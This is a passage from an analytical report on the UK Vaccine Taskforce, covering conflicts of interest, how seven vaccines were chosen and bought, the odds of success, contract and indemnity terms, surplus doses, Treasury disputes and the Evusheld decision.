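The contacts that made these recruits useful also created conflicts of interest. Steve Bagshaw, for example, had run the British business of Fujifilm Diosynth, a contract manufacturer. He then worked on McCubbin's team, which helped Novavax secure production slots at Fujifilm's factory in Billingham. His knowledge of the company was presumably an advantage, and Bingham's account suggests nothing improper. But officials could not assume that every former executive would be impartial about an old employer. Bates's position raised a similar concern, since the BIA represented an industry in which the Taskforce was investing.

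At first the Taskforce relied on a general BEIS policy on conflicts of interest from 2018. Everyone who joined, including members of the two original boards, had to declare their conflicts on a form. The human resources department kept a register and shared it with the Taskforce's programme office every week. By December 2020, 38 people had declared at least one conflict. This figure gives little indication of how serious the conflicts were, and a low number might have been more worrying in a team with so many recruits from industry.

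BEIS tightened its controls on conflicts of interest after a review in November 2020, and the Taskforce got its own policy in March 2021. The policy required permanent and fixed-term staff, secondees, agency workers, contractors, consultants and advisers to declare any actual, potential or perceived conflict related to their work. It was sensible but came late. The Taskforce had signed its first five vaccine contracts by December 2020, so the older rules applied when the largest sums were at stake.

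After an expert declares an interest, the team must still decide how to handle it. Dix's company, C4X, had a deal with Sanofi that had nothing to do with vaccines. Dix had declared it and said he had no personal involvement. Dan Osgood still told him that he had a real conflict, and Dix had to leave a discussion of the Sanofi vaccine, which he had assessed. He took this as a sign that civil servants distrusted their colleagues from industry and suspected them of seeking personal gain. Osgood's caution is easy to defend, because asking someone to leave the room is a normal response to a conflict, but it meant that the discussion went on without the person who had led the assessment.

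Bingham told the Inquiry that nobody in the Taskforce was involved with a Covid-19 vaccine company. That did not rule out other interests in vaccines. Labmate Online's *UK's Vaccine Taskforce Appoints Deputy Head* (2020) identified Dix as chairman of Touchlight, a genetic medicines company developing vaccines and other products. Touchlight was not one of the seven suppliers the UK chose.

The original advisory board had been much closer to the sellers. Its members included Mene Pangalos, a senior AstraZeneca executive; Robin Shattock, who was developing Imperial's vaccine; and the Oxford professor John Bell. Bell said in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir John Bell* (2025) that he was extensively involved in managing the Oxford-AstraZeneca programme, including its contracts. According to Dix, before he arrived BEIS and this board had decided to fund the Oxford vaccine and help license it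 to AstraZeneca, and Imperial's vaccine had also received money. Dix did not say what part the three men played in the decisions about their own vaccines. His team later reviewed the Oxford vaccine and recommended that the government keep supporting it.

The advisory board held its last regular meeting on 3 July 2020. Many of its members later worked for the Taskforce as secondees or contractors, but those leading vaccine development stayed outside. Jones explained that this let them concentrate on their vaccines and reduced the risk of conflicts. Officials from the medicines regulator, who had attended Taskforce boards from the start, stepped down in September. They would soon have to decide whether the vaccines the Taskforce was buying were safe and effective.

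## Buying several vaccines before any was known to work

The Taskforce chose a portfolio of vaccines because it expected most of those it studied to fail. Its business case put the chance that any one vaccine would prove safe and effective at 5% on pessimistic assumptions and 10% on optimistic ones. DSIT's *Opening Statement on Behalf of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) cited a study of past vaccines against viral diseases, which found a 10% chance of getting from phase 2 trials, the middle stage of testing in people, to a licence within ten years.

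### From 190 candidates to seven

In April 2020 BEIS counted about 190 Covid-19 vaccines in development around the world. According to the National Audit Office, the Taskforce narrowed them down as follows:

1. It dropped every vaccine that could not start clinical trials in 2020, since even a good one would arrive too late. About 50 remained.
2. It asked what each vaccine was likely to do for the immune system (give immunity, say, or only reduce symptoms) and whether the company could deliver what it promised. This left 23.
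3. It chose 12 of the 23 for the first due diligence checks.
4. It began commercial negotiations with six companies and kept talking to others.

The due diligence reports assessed each vaccine in words rather than with a common score, which made it harder to see why one was chosen over another. Officials explained that ministers decided on each vaccine as information came in, and that nobody could compare different types in real time. Some companies were also slow to send their data, and a few never replied. A short written ranking would still have taken little work, and it would have helped outsiders check the choices of a team with close ties to the industry. A numerical score might have looked more exact than the evidence allowed.

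The Taskforce wanted the most promising vaccines of each of four types.

| Type | How it works | Vaccines chosen | UK approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Gives the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus | Pfizer-BioNTech; Moderna | 2 December 2020; 8 January 2021 |
| Viral vector | Uses a harmless virus to carry similar instructions | Oxford-AstraZeneca; Janssen | 30 December 2020; 28 May 2021 |
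| Protein | Contains a piece of the virus made in a factory | Novavax; Sanofi-GSK | 3 February 2022; 21 December 2022 |
| Inactivated virus | Contains the whole virus, treated so that it cannot cause disease | Valneva | 14 April 2022 |

No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine, and experience with viral vectors was limited. Protein and inactivated vaccines had a long record but took longer to develop. Buying all four types gave the UK a chance of an early vaccine, with more conventional ones as a fallback.

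The Taskforce bought fewer vaccines than it first planned. In a presentation on 7 May 2020, Bingham suggested that the UK might need 10 to 12, an estimate she later described to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry as "fingers in the air". The June business case proposed 12, with an option on two more. In early November BEIS cut the maximum to nine, and the Taskforce stopped at seven.

Bingham said due diligence showed that the UK could cover every type with fewer vaccines. She rejected the suggestion in other witnesses' statements that the Taskforce had to pursue everything it could. The National Audit Office likewise attributed the November cut to better information about how the vaccines were progressing.

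Cost may also have played a part, although neither gave it as a reason. BEIS had expected to pay an average of £294 million per vaccine, including tax and a reserve for unexpected costs. Twelve vaccines at that price would have cost £3.5 billion, but the seven deals alone came to £3.7 billion. Treasury officials had also wanted a budget tight enough to make the Taskforce concentrate on the best candidates.

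### The chance of at least one success

Suppose the UK buys *n* vaccines, each with the same independent chance *p* of working. The chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With seven vaccines, that chance is 52% if *p* is 10% and 30% if *p* is 5%. With twelve, it is 72% and 46%.

Bingham said the original 10 to 12 vaccines were meant to let the Taskforce assume that one would succeed. Ten vaccines with a 10% chance each produce one success on average, but there is a 35% chance that all ten fail.

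The formula may also explain why BEIS estimated in June 2020 that the whole programme had a 26% to 77% chance of success. Fourteen vaccines at 10% each, the most the business case allowed for, give 77%, and six at 5% each give 26%. This could be a coincidence, since the National Audit Office did not explain how BEIS reached its figures.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that vaccines fail independently. Some failures are independent, such as a mistake in one company's formula or a problem at one factory. But nearly all the leading vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, its spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, they could all have failed together. Every vaccine tried so far against HIV, which mutates very quickly, has failed.

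Suppose, for example, that there is a 15% chance that the shared target works, and that if it does, each vaccine has a two-thirds chance of succeeding. Each vaccine still has a 10% chance overall (two-thirds of 15%), but the chance that at least one of *n* vaccines works is now 15% × (1 − (1/3)^*n*), which never exceeds 15%.

| Vaccines bought | Independent, 5% each | Independent, 10% each | Shared target, 10% each |
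|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 13% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 14% |
| 7 | 30% | 52% | 15% |
| 12 | 46% | 72% | 15% |

If the vaccines share a target, three provide almost as much protection as twelve. The true position in 2020 was probably between the last two columns. A portfolio is most useful when its members would fail for different reasons, which also matters when a research funder such as AISI awards grants.

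The Taskforce was right to consider the types of vaccine it bought as well as the number. Two mRNA vaccines might both fail because of a flaw in mRNA technology, which a protein vaccine would not share. Having four types did much less to protect the UK if the spike protein turned out to be a bad target, because most of the vaccines relied on it. Valneva's vaccine was a partial exception because it exposed the immune system to the whole virus.

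### Seven approvals out of seven

The British regulator eventually approved all seven vaccines. With an independent 10% chance for each, the odds against this would have been ten million to one. In the shared-target model, they would have been a little over a hundred to one.

In the shared-target model, one vaccine's success would show that the target was sound and raise the chance for each of the others from 10% to 67%. Something like this happened in November 2020, when the first large trials reported strong results. The model also implies that seven approvals are much weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the uncertainty may have been about a single question, whether the spike protein was a good target, and it turned out to be one.

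The Taskforce's estimates were probably too low, but there are reasons not to judge them too harshly. The 5% to 10% figure was a general estimate for a vaccine at an early stage, and the Taskforce then picked seven that its experts thought were better than most. The historical failure rates also came from ordinary times, when companies had less money and less reason to hurry. In 2020 governments were paying for trials and factories, and any company with a working vaccine could expect enormous demand.

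Third, the Taskforce needed a vaccine soon. Only two of the seven won approval in 2020, with two more following in the first half of 2021 and the other three in 2022. If each had an independent 10% chance of approval in 2020, two or more would have been approved that year about 15% of the time, so the result was lucky but not astonishing.

By July 2021 the UK had offered every adult a first dose, so the last three vaccines arrived too late for the original campaign. They had still been useful as insurance while nobody knew whether they would be needed. But the Taskforce would have been wrong to treat all seven as equally likely to arrive on time.

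The Taskforce came close to making this mistake in December 2020, when Moderna offered a small number of extra doses for January. The Taskforce advised ministers to decline, saying that AstraZeneca's contract would cover the whole population and that it expected the Janssen and Novavax vaccines by the middle of 2021. Treasury officials suggested waiting until January because Moderna's vaccine was better understood than Janssen's or Novavax's and the regulator had not yet approved AstraZeneca's. The Treasury was right to be wary, because the UK never used Janssen's vaccine and Novavax's was more than six months late.

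Having several types of vaccine was still useful after they had been shown to work. In April 2021, after reports of rare blood clots, official advice was to offer people under 30 an alternative to the AstraZeneca vaccine, and the Taskforce ordered 20 million more doses from Pfizer as a precaution. That autumn the government's vaccination advisers preferred mRNA vaccines for boosters, with AstraZeneca's as the alternative for people who could not have one.

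### What the contracts said

Buying at risk meant paying for factories and trials at the same time, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Companies normally wait for trial results before they start large-scale production. Bingham estimated that waiting would have added a year.

The National Audit Office did not publish the price of each vaccine, because BEIS was still negotiating and feared that disclosure would weaken its position. The totals give a rough idea of the cost per dose and how much money was at risk.

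| Deals at 8 December 2020 | Doses | Expected cost | Average per dose | Paid upfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five signed contracts | 267 million | £2.9 billion | about £11 | £914 million |
| Two non-binding agreements (Janssen and Sanofi-GSK) | 90 million | £0.8 billion | about £9 | none reported |

These averages hide a wide range of prices. AstraZeneca, for instance, sold its vaccine at cost, while Treasury officials described Pfizer's as expensive.

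If the regulator approved a vaccine, the upfront payment counted towards the price of the doses. If it did not, one company would have had to refund the full payment, two would have had to refund part of it, and the other two could have kept it all. The most the UK could lose in upfront payments was therefore somewhat less than £914 million, or under a third of the contracts' expected cost.

Four of the five contracts also gave the UK some priority if doses ran short. One of the four limited that priority to the number of doses in the original order. Another gave the UK first claim to doses made in British factories but no priority on supplies from abroad. None of the five contracts gave the UK rights to the technology behind the vaccines.

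#### Indemnities

Every vaccine company the Taskforce spoke to wanted legal protection in case its product harmed people. American law gives vaccine makers immunity from most injury claims in a pandemic, and the companies asked the UK for similar protection. Bingham recalled that people in government reacted with disbelief when she first raised the subject.

The government refused to change the law but agreed to negotiate an indemnity with each company. Patients could still sue the manufacturer, and the government would cover damages only in the circumstances the contract specified. Four of the five contracts signed by 8 December 2020 did not cap the amount the government might have to pay.

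Little (2024) explained in *Module 4 — HM Treasury statement* that the indemnity terms varied. Some indemnities did not cover gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or defective products. Some companies wanted protection even against their own negligence. The Treasury considered each request separately and accepted unusual terms when it thought losing the vaccine would be worse.

An indemnity can make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its mistakes. Safety testing reduced this danger. Bingham said that the main trials enrolled 40,000 to 50,000 people each, about twice as many as the largest earlier vaccine trials, and that regulators required an extra 30 days of safety monitoring before they would consider an application. The government could also stop using a vaccine if it became worried about harm. The expected cost of £2.9 billion did not include any future claims,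 so the vaccines could end up costing the government more.

The UK probably could not have avoided indemnities altogether. Other governments were offering them, and both Bingham and Little thought the UK would probably have got few or no vaccines without them.

#### What the UK could offer

The UK was a small customer, but the Taskforce could offer vaccine companies help with factories and, most valuably, with clinical trials. The NHS and its research network could find volunteers across the country, and AstraZeneca, Novavax, Janssen and Valneva all ran trials in the UK.

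The Taskforce could also point to a regulator willing to start work early. A company normally sends the regulator a complete file once its trials have finished. June Raine, the head of the British medicines regulator, asked for each set of data as soon as it was ready. Her staff could review the early laboratory and manufacturing data while the trials were running, and only had to check the last results at the end. This saved time without removing any of the checks. Early review appealed to companies competing to produce a vaccine, since an early approval in one country could help show other countries that their vaccine worked.

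### The Pfizer-BioNTech deal

In July 2020 the Taskforce was about to announce an outline agreement with Pfizer and BioNTech that was not meant to be legally binding. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the White House then said it would requisition the vaccine under the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers.

Pfizer and BioNTech agreed that if the UK accepted binding terms on indemnities, they would tell the White House that the UK had already signed up, and would refuse to hand over the UK's doses. The Taskforce sent back binding wording within 24 hours.

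The Treasury approved the money almost as quickly. Its officials had advised Steve Barclay that the vaccine was expensive but good value, because a working vaccine would help the economy so much. The UK struck its deal two days before the US. In October ministers approved the final contract for 40 million doses, which Bingham said was the most the UK could get.

The episode shows why speed mattered, but what would have happened if the UK had been slower is hard to know. The account of the threat comes from Bingham, and the evidence includes no account from the White House or Pfizer. The US may have been bluffing, or it may have dropped the idea once it had its own contract. Counsel to the Inquiry described a plan to requisition supplies within the US, and the first doses given in the UK came from Pfizer's factory in Belgium, so a requisition might not have affected them.

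Even so, acting quickly was the right decision. The UK would have had to give Pfizer an indemnity anyway, and Bingham said the terms were similar to those for other companies. The UK gave up very little by agreeing a few weeks early, and if it had waited, it might have lost its place in the queue for the vaccine that finished first.

### Where the doses went

The figures below, in millions of doses, are from the UK government's review and show where the vaccine orders stood when the Taskforce closed in September 2022. The original orders include 10 million Moderna doses that the Taskforce added to its first order of 7 million.

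| Vaccine | Original order | Order by September 2022 | Used in the UK | Offered to other countries | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | 100 | 100 | about 50 | 50.5 | 0 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 40 | 189 | roughly 100, including Moderna | 0 | 0 |
| Moderna | 17 | 77 | included above | 15 | 0 |
| Janssen | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Novavax | 60 | 1 to 16 | very few | 14.7, bought through COVAX | 44 to 59 |
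| Sanofi-GSK | 60 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 52.5 |
| Valneva | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The original orders came to 367 million doses. The UK later cancelled almost half of them (between 167 and 182 million) and offered about 70 million AstraZeneca and Janssen doses to other countries. It ordered another 209 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna during 2021, mostly for boosters.

Only 4% of the vaccine that reached the NHS in England had gone to waste by the end of October 2021. The Taskforce also avoided waste by lending Pfizer doses to Australia and South Korea, which returned the same number later that year.

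### Whether the UK bought too much

If all seven vaccines had worked and arrived on time, the original orders would have been enough for about 200 million people, three times the population. The Taskforce ordered this many because it did not expect them all to work. It ordered 60 million doses each of Novavax, Sanofi-GSK and Valneva, enough to give two doses to all 30 million people in the priority groups. The 30 million doses of Janssen's single-dose vaccine would have covered the same number, so any one of these four vaccines could have covered the priority groups if all the others had failed.

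The Taskforce forecast that each vaccine had a 10% chance of success. At that rate, its orders would on average have produced enough for only 20 million people, so by that forecast it was more likely to end up with too little vaccine than too much.

Even under pessimistic assumptions, the expected benefit of this insurance exceeded the expected cost of the contracts. BEIS put the benefits of the programme at between £11 billion and £231 billion, leaving out wider health and social benefits. In the pessimistic model, where all the vaccines share a target, the five signed contracts had a 15% chance of producing at least one working vaccine. If that outcome was worth only the lowest BEIS figure, the contracts' expected benefit was about £1.6 billion. Their expected cost was about £1.1 billion, even with no refunds, because the UK would make some payments only if a vaccine worked. This comparison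 leaves out the cost of running the Taskforce, building factories and paying any indemnity claims.

The seventh vaccine is harder to justify on the same basis. At the average price, one more contract would have cost about £220 million after allowing for the chance of failure. If each vaccine has an independent 10% chance of success, the seventh raises the chance of having at least one that works by 5.3 percentage points, which is worth nearly £600 million at BEIS's lowest value. But if the vaccines share a target, the seventh adds only about 0.01 percentage points, worth £1.5 million at BEIS's lowest value and £32 million at its highest.

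The chance that every vaccine would fail was one reason to buy seven. An extra vaccine might also arrive sooner, supply more doses or suit people who could not have the others. Supply was so uncertain in 2020 that these were good reasons to buy several, but they apply much more strongly to a vaccine due in early 2021 than to one due a year later. With hindsight, the UK could have managed without the last three to win approval, but it would have been much harder to know in advance which three those would be.

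#### Valneva

The government ended its contract with Valneva in September 2021, by which time the UK had offered every adult a first dose. According to Little, ministers acted on the Taskforce's recommendation after a study showed that the vaccine was ineffective as a third dose. The study was probably COV-BOOST, a trial of seven vaccines as boosters that the Taskforce had helped to fund. Its early results reached the government in mid-August. The government also alleged at the time that Valneva had breached the contract, which the company denied.

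The regulator approved the vaccine the following April. The approval was for people's first doses, and the UK now mainly needed boosters, so it does not show that cancelling was a mistake. A buyer that orders seven vaccines in case most fail should expect to cancel some orders if most succeed. The UK lost whatever it had already paid and could not recover, but avoided buying millions of doses it had little use for.

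Bingham told the Inquiry that officials distrusted the industry, and gave the treatment of Valneva and Novavax as examples, though counsel stopped her from going into detail. The government ended Valneva's contract, while Novavax kept part of its order under a new agreement the Taskforce negotiated in 2022. The UK would take a small number of Novavax doses, and more only if its vaccination advisers recommended them for general use. A small company that loses its main customer may be reluctant to take the same risk in the next pandemic, and the saving on unwanted doses does not account for this.

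#### The later orders

Some of the 2021 purchases are easier to criticise as over-buying. By then the government knew that the vaccines worked, so the argument for buying several in case some failed no longer applied. It was now betting on how many boosters people would need and how many people would take them.

The government placed its largest order in late 2021, when the Omicron variant appeared, agreeing to buy 114 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna for the next two years. Treasury officials knew this might leave a surplus but thought that running short would be worse. In January 2022 the minister in charge of public spending warned that too few people were taking up boosters. By March the Treasury expected 75 million spare doses at the end of the year, worth £1.4 billion, on top of the 100 million that the UK had promised to other countries. The Treasury later approved write-offs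 for doses that DHSC had to throw away.

A smaller purchase, of Novavax doses through COVAX, is even harder to defend. In 2021 the UK accepted an offer of 14.7 million doses, although it already had 60 million on order from the company. Buying the same vaccine twice could protect the UK against a delay in one supply chain, but not against the vaccine failing or being approved late. Treasury officials had at first advised against the purchase. The vaccine was approved only in February 2022, and three months later the UK donated all the doses it had bought through COVAX.

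#### Doses for other countries

A surplus in the UK could also mean a shortage elsewhere. In 2021, the UK had spare AstraZeneca and Janssen doses while many countries could not get enough. Not every order had this effect. Cancelling Valneva's contract, for example, did not make an approved vaccine available to anyone that year.

The UK promised to donate 30 million doses by the end of 2021 and met that target. The first reached Jamaica on 30 July, almost eight months after the UK had started vaccinating its own population. Bingham thought this was much too slow and said the UK was not among the top ten donors in 2021. Most of the 84.4 million doses the UK eventually delivered went out in the first half of 2022, when supplies were better and demand was falling.

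One difficulty was that the Treasury wanted the UK to recover the cost of spare doses or pay for donations from the existing aid budget, which the government had recently cut to 0.5% of national income. There were also good reasons to keep some doses while it was unclear how long protection would last. But a government that deliberately orders more than it needs can expect a surplus if the vaccines work. The Foreign Office circulated its paper on how to share spare doses in February 2021, six months after the UK signed its first contract.

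## Whom the Taskforce answered to

Bingham reported directly to the prime minister, and the Treasury relaxed several of its rules for her team, but ministers from four departments still decided which vaccines to buy. Admirers of the Taskforce often say that it moved fast because it bypassed government departments, which is only partly true.

| | What it means | Who had it in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the prime minister | Being able to take a problem straight to him | Bingham |
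| Formal accountability | Having to answer to a superior for the work | Bingham to the prime minister; Nick Elliott, the director general, to BEIS |
| Authority to spend | Being able to commit public money | Officials up to a limit, ministers above it |
| Answerability to Parliament | Having to explain the work and its cost to MPs | The business secretary, and the BEIS accounting officer for the money |

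### The line to the prime minister

Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that her direct line to Boris Johnson was "worth its weight in gold". Alok Sharma, the business secretary, told the inquiry (2025) that the link had been very important, and that whoever led a similar group in future should also report to the prime minister. His view carries some weight because Bingham could use that link to bypass him.

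Bingham had regular catch-ups with Sharma, but said that those with Johnson and his office were "not very regular". Johnson mainly gave her a clear instruction, which he kept repeating, to act quickly because people were dying. She could also go to him when the rest of government was in her way, as she did in July 2020 during a dispute with the Treasury.

Bingham agreed that the Taskforce had remained a formal part of BEIS, which answered to Parliament for it. Jones wrote that the Taskforce had reported to ministers from the start and that every investment proposal needed a full business case. The accounting officer then assessed it in the usual way. According to Little, however, the Treasury accepted short documents for urgent requests early in the pandemic.

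The Taskforce had two lines of authority. Bingham chaired the steering group, which set the strategy, and reported to the prime minister. Elliott chaired a separate programme board, which oversaw the work on the government's behalf, and he could spend only what the BEIS permanent secretary had delegated to him. If they had fallen out, each could have appealed to a different superior. Bingham thought her steering group, which included Elliott, was excellent, so the arrangement seems to have worked for them, though it could easily have gone worse with two other people.

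The direct line to the prime minister may not have continued after she left. The governance chart for July 2020 includes the prime minister, but the chart for February 2021, two months after her departure, lists only the business secretary, the vaccines minister and officials.

Accountability to Parliament also became more complicated in 2021. In February the permanent secretaries of BEIS and DHSC advised that their ministers should share responsibility for the Taskforce. Under a formal agreement that took effect on 1 August, the health secretary would answer to Parliament for buying and supplying vaccines, and the business secretary for manufacturing them. An MP asking why doses were late might therefore have had to question both ministers.

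The National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, had been scrutinising the Taskforce since its first year. Bingham complained that it had spent five months of her short term on an audit, which she called "completely ridiculous". Counsel stopped her there because parliamentary privilege limits how far an inquiry can question Parliament's own proceedings. Her irritation is understandable, since the audit took up time during an emergency, but the audit is also good evidence that the Taskforce had not escaped scrutiny.

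### Why BEIS and not DHSC

Until March 2020 DHSC was responsible for developing a Covid-19 vaccine. Patrick Vallance and others worried that vaccines were getting too little attention because the department had so much else to deal with. Vallance also argued that somebody first had to develop a vaccine and find factories that could make it, so this was not mainly a job of buying and distributing doses, as it would be for a disease that already had a vaccine.

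When Vallance proposed the Taskforce, he wrote to Dominic Cummings, "It can't all just sit in DHSC." The cabinet secretary chose BEIS on 25 March. The next day, Vallance and Mark Walport, who headed the country's largest public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), put the plan to Sharma, and he agreed in writing the same day.

BEIS was a sensible choice. It oversaw UKRI, and it knew the life sciences industry through the Office for Life Sciences, a small unit it ran jointly with DHSC. Treasury officials had also been concerned that responsibility for developing, buying and making vaccines was spread across several parts of government. Bingham wanted to be in BEIS because she saw the job as a commercial one.

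But the choice depended partly on who happened to be chief scientific adviser. Setting up new teams was not part of the job, and Vallance could do it because he had worked as a doctor and in the drug industry. When the Inquiry asked Jones whether a different adviser would have created the Taskforce, she could not say, but she thought vaccines might have stayed with DHSC. She warned that the adviser in the next emergency might not have a medical background.

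So the government did bypass one department, DHSC, but it gave responsibility for vaccines to another, and DHSC still had to decide who would be vaccinated and organise the vaccinations.

BEIS and DHSC did not always get on. The agenda for a meeting on 11 May 2020 called Bingham's new team the Vaccine and Therapeutics Taskforce. Therapeutics were her own field, but when she asked around she found "open warfare" between the two departments over them. She also thought too many people were already involved, and that vaccines would be the way out of the pandemic. On 13 May Johnson decided that a separate taskforce in DHSC should handle treatments. Bingham's team kept the antibodies meant to protect people who could not benefit from a vaccine, and this later caused its most serious disagreement with DHSC.

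### The dispute with the Treasury

Bingham said that the Taskforce submitted its business case in June 2020 and did not get Treasury approval until 11 September. Little said that the Treasury had approved most of the Taskforce's requests within 24 to 48 hours. These accounts could both be true if the business case was one of the exceptions.

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | The Taskforce gave BEIS its business case for the whole programme |
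| 3 July | The case reached the Treasury, with a request for £5.3 billion |
| 17 July | A panel of officials chaired by Little examined it |
| 22 July | Bingham complained to the prime minister |
| 23 July | Little and Bingham met |
| 29 July | A revised case went to Steve Barclay, the Treasury minister in charge of public spending |
| 31 July | Barclay approved £5.23 billion |
| 4 August | Barclay approved the Taskforce's administrative costs |
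| 11 September | BEIS received its allocation, after more negotiation over the conditions |

Little was talking about individual deals, and Bingham about the budget for the whole programme. The budget took up to three and a half months from the first submission to the final allocation, but only four weeks from the day the Treasury received the case to the day its minister approved the money. Part of the delay Bingham described came before the Treasury had seen the case.

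Bingham objected to having to go back to the Treasury for every deal and also face "endless questions" about the programme. She did not object to having a budget examined, and pointed out that she expects budgets from the companies she invests in. After the meeting on 17 July, Little sent her a friendly email saying that the breakdown of costs, the Taskforce's staff and skills, and its governance needed more work. Bingham replied that she was very disappointed. She had asked for a meeting at the start of July, and the Taskforce still had no money even for its daily work. She had told the prime minister that the biggest risk to the Taskforce was the government itself, and he had been shocked. She thought government had sped up only for the Pfizer-BioNTech deal. She blamed the Cabinet Office's controls on commercial contracts as well as the Treasury.

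According to Little, the Treasury did not know that Bingham was unhappy until she complained to Johnson. Its officials had attended the Taskforce's meetings every day. They had approved every request for money, £1.3 billion in all, and had not blocked or unnecessarily delayed any deal. While examining the business case, they also approved agreements with Pfizer-BioNTech, Sanofi-GSK and Valneva, and the purchase of the factory in Braintree.

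The Treasury also thought the business case was not ready. The Taskforce changed the total it requested several times between 3 and 17 July. Officials considered its plans for governing the programme "highly novel" and feared the Treasury would be unable to assure Parliament that the money was well spent.

The Treasury has the stronger case on individual deals. Sharma, Bingham's own minister, did not remember any particular delay in getting them funded, and thought that a few weeks was fast for a budget of more than £5 billion. But Bingham has the stronger case on the budget, and Little accepted that the Taskforce could not go on for long without stable funding. A team that has to request money for each deal spends much of its effort on those requests, and cannot easily plan a portfolio without knowing how much it can spend in total.

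The dispute also suggests that access to the prime minister could make a matter more urgent without changing who decided it. Little met Bingham the day after the complaint, agreed that Treasury officials would join the steering group's meetings, and promised to settle the business case within a week or so. Barclay approved it eight days later. Officials on both sides had already been working on the case since 17 July, so approval might have come in August anyway. Nothing in either account suggests that Johnson overruled the Treasury, which still examined the revised case and set conditions.

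### One panel instead of three approvals

The revised business case proposed a ministerial panel to replace the usual series of separate approvals, in which a change that satisfied one department might mean going back to another. The ministers on the panel considered a single business case together.

Sharma chaired the panel. Barclay represented the Treasury, Lord Agnew represented the Cabinet Office, and DHSC also sent a minister. A Foreign Office minister could join when a decision affected other countries. The panel met eight times from 27 August to 31 December 2020.

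A vaccine deal reached the panel in roughly this order:

1. Clive Dix's team assessed the vaccine and worked out with the company what the UK might buy.
2. The steering group, under Bingham, decided whether to recommend the deal.
3. Madelaine McTernan's team negotiated the legal terms, while officials wrote the business case.
4. The Taskforce's investment panel, chaired by the BEIS official Dan Osgood, considered the case.
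5. The BEIS investment committee examined it, and the department's accounting officer assessed it.
6. The ministerial panel made the decision.

The panel's first decision was on the AstraZeneca contract. Treasury officials warned Barclay that a binding contract might leave the UK with more vaccine than it needed, but advised him to approve it because getting the vaccine early was worth that risk. The panel met on 27 August and the UK signed the contract the next day.

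Bingham liked the panel because ministers had to say yes or no, though in practice they could give other answers. On 6 October the Taskforce recommended buying 5 million doses from Moderna in case the AstraZeneca or Pfizer vaccine failed, and the panel told it to carry on negotiating. The Taskforce returned for approval of binding terms on 16 November, by which time Moderna had strong trial results. Going to the panel was still much quicker than seeking a separate answer from each department.

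The panel also made the Treasury share responsibility for each purchase. Normally the Treasury can question a department's plan from outside and leave the department to defend the result, but here a Treasury minister sat on the panel and had agreed to the deal. Sharma thought a future government should consider bringing the Treasury and Cabinet Office into such decisions from the start of an emergency.

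The ordinary rules on ministers' conduct also still applied. In April 2020 the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, withdrew from all commercial decisions about Moderna because of a previously disclosed family holding in the company. Barclay made those decisions instead.

#### The spending limits

Accounts of the Taskforce mention several spending limits, which differ mostly because they belonged to different controls.

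| Limit | What it allowed | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million | Commercial spending without Cabinet Office consent | BEIS in normal times |
| £50 million | Commercial spending without Cabinet Office consent | The vaccine programme |
| £70 million | Spending without Treasury consent | BEIS in normal times, and the Taskforce until summer 2020 |
| £150 million | Spending without Treasury consent | The vaccine programme, under the terms Barclay approved on 31 July 2020 |

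The £50 million figure also appears on the July 2020 governance chart, as the most that the Taskforce's investment panel could approve. Little described a later arrangement in which senior officials decided on spending between £50 million and £150 million. The most likely explanation is that the chart came before the new rules and the panel's limit rose when the Treasury agreed to them.

Officials probably could not approve vaccine deals below £150 million by themselves, although Jones's description of the ministerial panel as dealing with contracts above that amount suggests that they could. According to Little, the Treasury's final terms let the investment panel approve spending below £150 million only if it was not for a vaccine deal. The indemnities in vaccine deals needed Treasury ministers' consent in any case. This would explain why ministers met in December 2020 to discuss a small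 number of extra doses from Moderna. The higher limit mainly helped with other spending, such as equipment and factories.

The Taskforce could also move money between financial years, and between day-to-day costs and investment, which may have mattered as much as the limits. Departments normally need the Treasury's permission to do either.

A chair from industry did not guarantee quick funding. Eddie Gray, a former senior drug company executive, chaired the Antivirals Taskforce that the government set up in 2021. In a closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), lawyers for the campaign group Clinically Vulnerable Families recalled his frustration at how long it took to get money for the drugs his team had chosen, and at getting far fewer than he had recommended. The vaccines were already working when his taskforce sought funding, so the Treasury had less reason to take risks on treatments.

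### Evusheld

The best test of the Taskforce's power is its failure to get the government to buy Evusheld. The drug supplied long-acting antibodies instead of relying on the patient's immune system to make them, and AstraZeneca designed it to protect people for six months or more. Officials told Sharma it might start working within 24 to 48 hours.

Bingham had insisted on keeping such drugs in the Taskforce's remit, since her instructions were to protect the whole population. Sharma backed the plan in May 2020, and the Taskforce signed a non-binding letter of intent for a million doses. The decision then moved away from the Taskforce in stages:

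- In the autumn AstraZeneca said that it could make only 2.5 million doses for the whole world, so the UK could not have a million.
- On 26 October Elliott wrote to Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, and to DHSC to ask exactly how many patients needed the drug.
- On 11 December, three days after the vaccination campaign began, Whitty sent his advice against a large purchase, with the suggestion of about 50,000 doses if ministers still wanted some.
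- On 18 December the ministerial panel heard about his advice. Sharma recalled the suggested maximum as 500,000 doses, ten times the figure in Whitty's letter, and thought the panel had agreed that the UK should buy the drug.
- In February 2021, after Bingham and Sharma had both left their posts, Whitty advised against buying in advance. His deputy, Jonathan Van-Tam, wrote that the figure was still 50,000.

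The government bought none in advance, and the British regulator did not approve Evusheld until spring 2022.

Sharma may have misremembered the figure, since he was speaking four years later. If ministers heard that figure at the time, they had a seriously wrong idea of the advice. The two versions of the February advice are easier to reconcile, because Whitty may have opposed a purchase while keeping 50,000 in mind as the most he could support, as he had in December.

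Whitty argued that the vaccines had changed the situation. If most people were protected, the virus might spread less, and it was hard to say how much an expensive new antibody would add. There was also little evidence yet that it worked. Sharma thought the antibody's first human trials had begun only in late autumn, whereas many of the vaccines the UK reserved had already been in trials.

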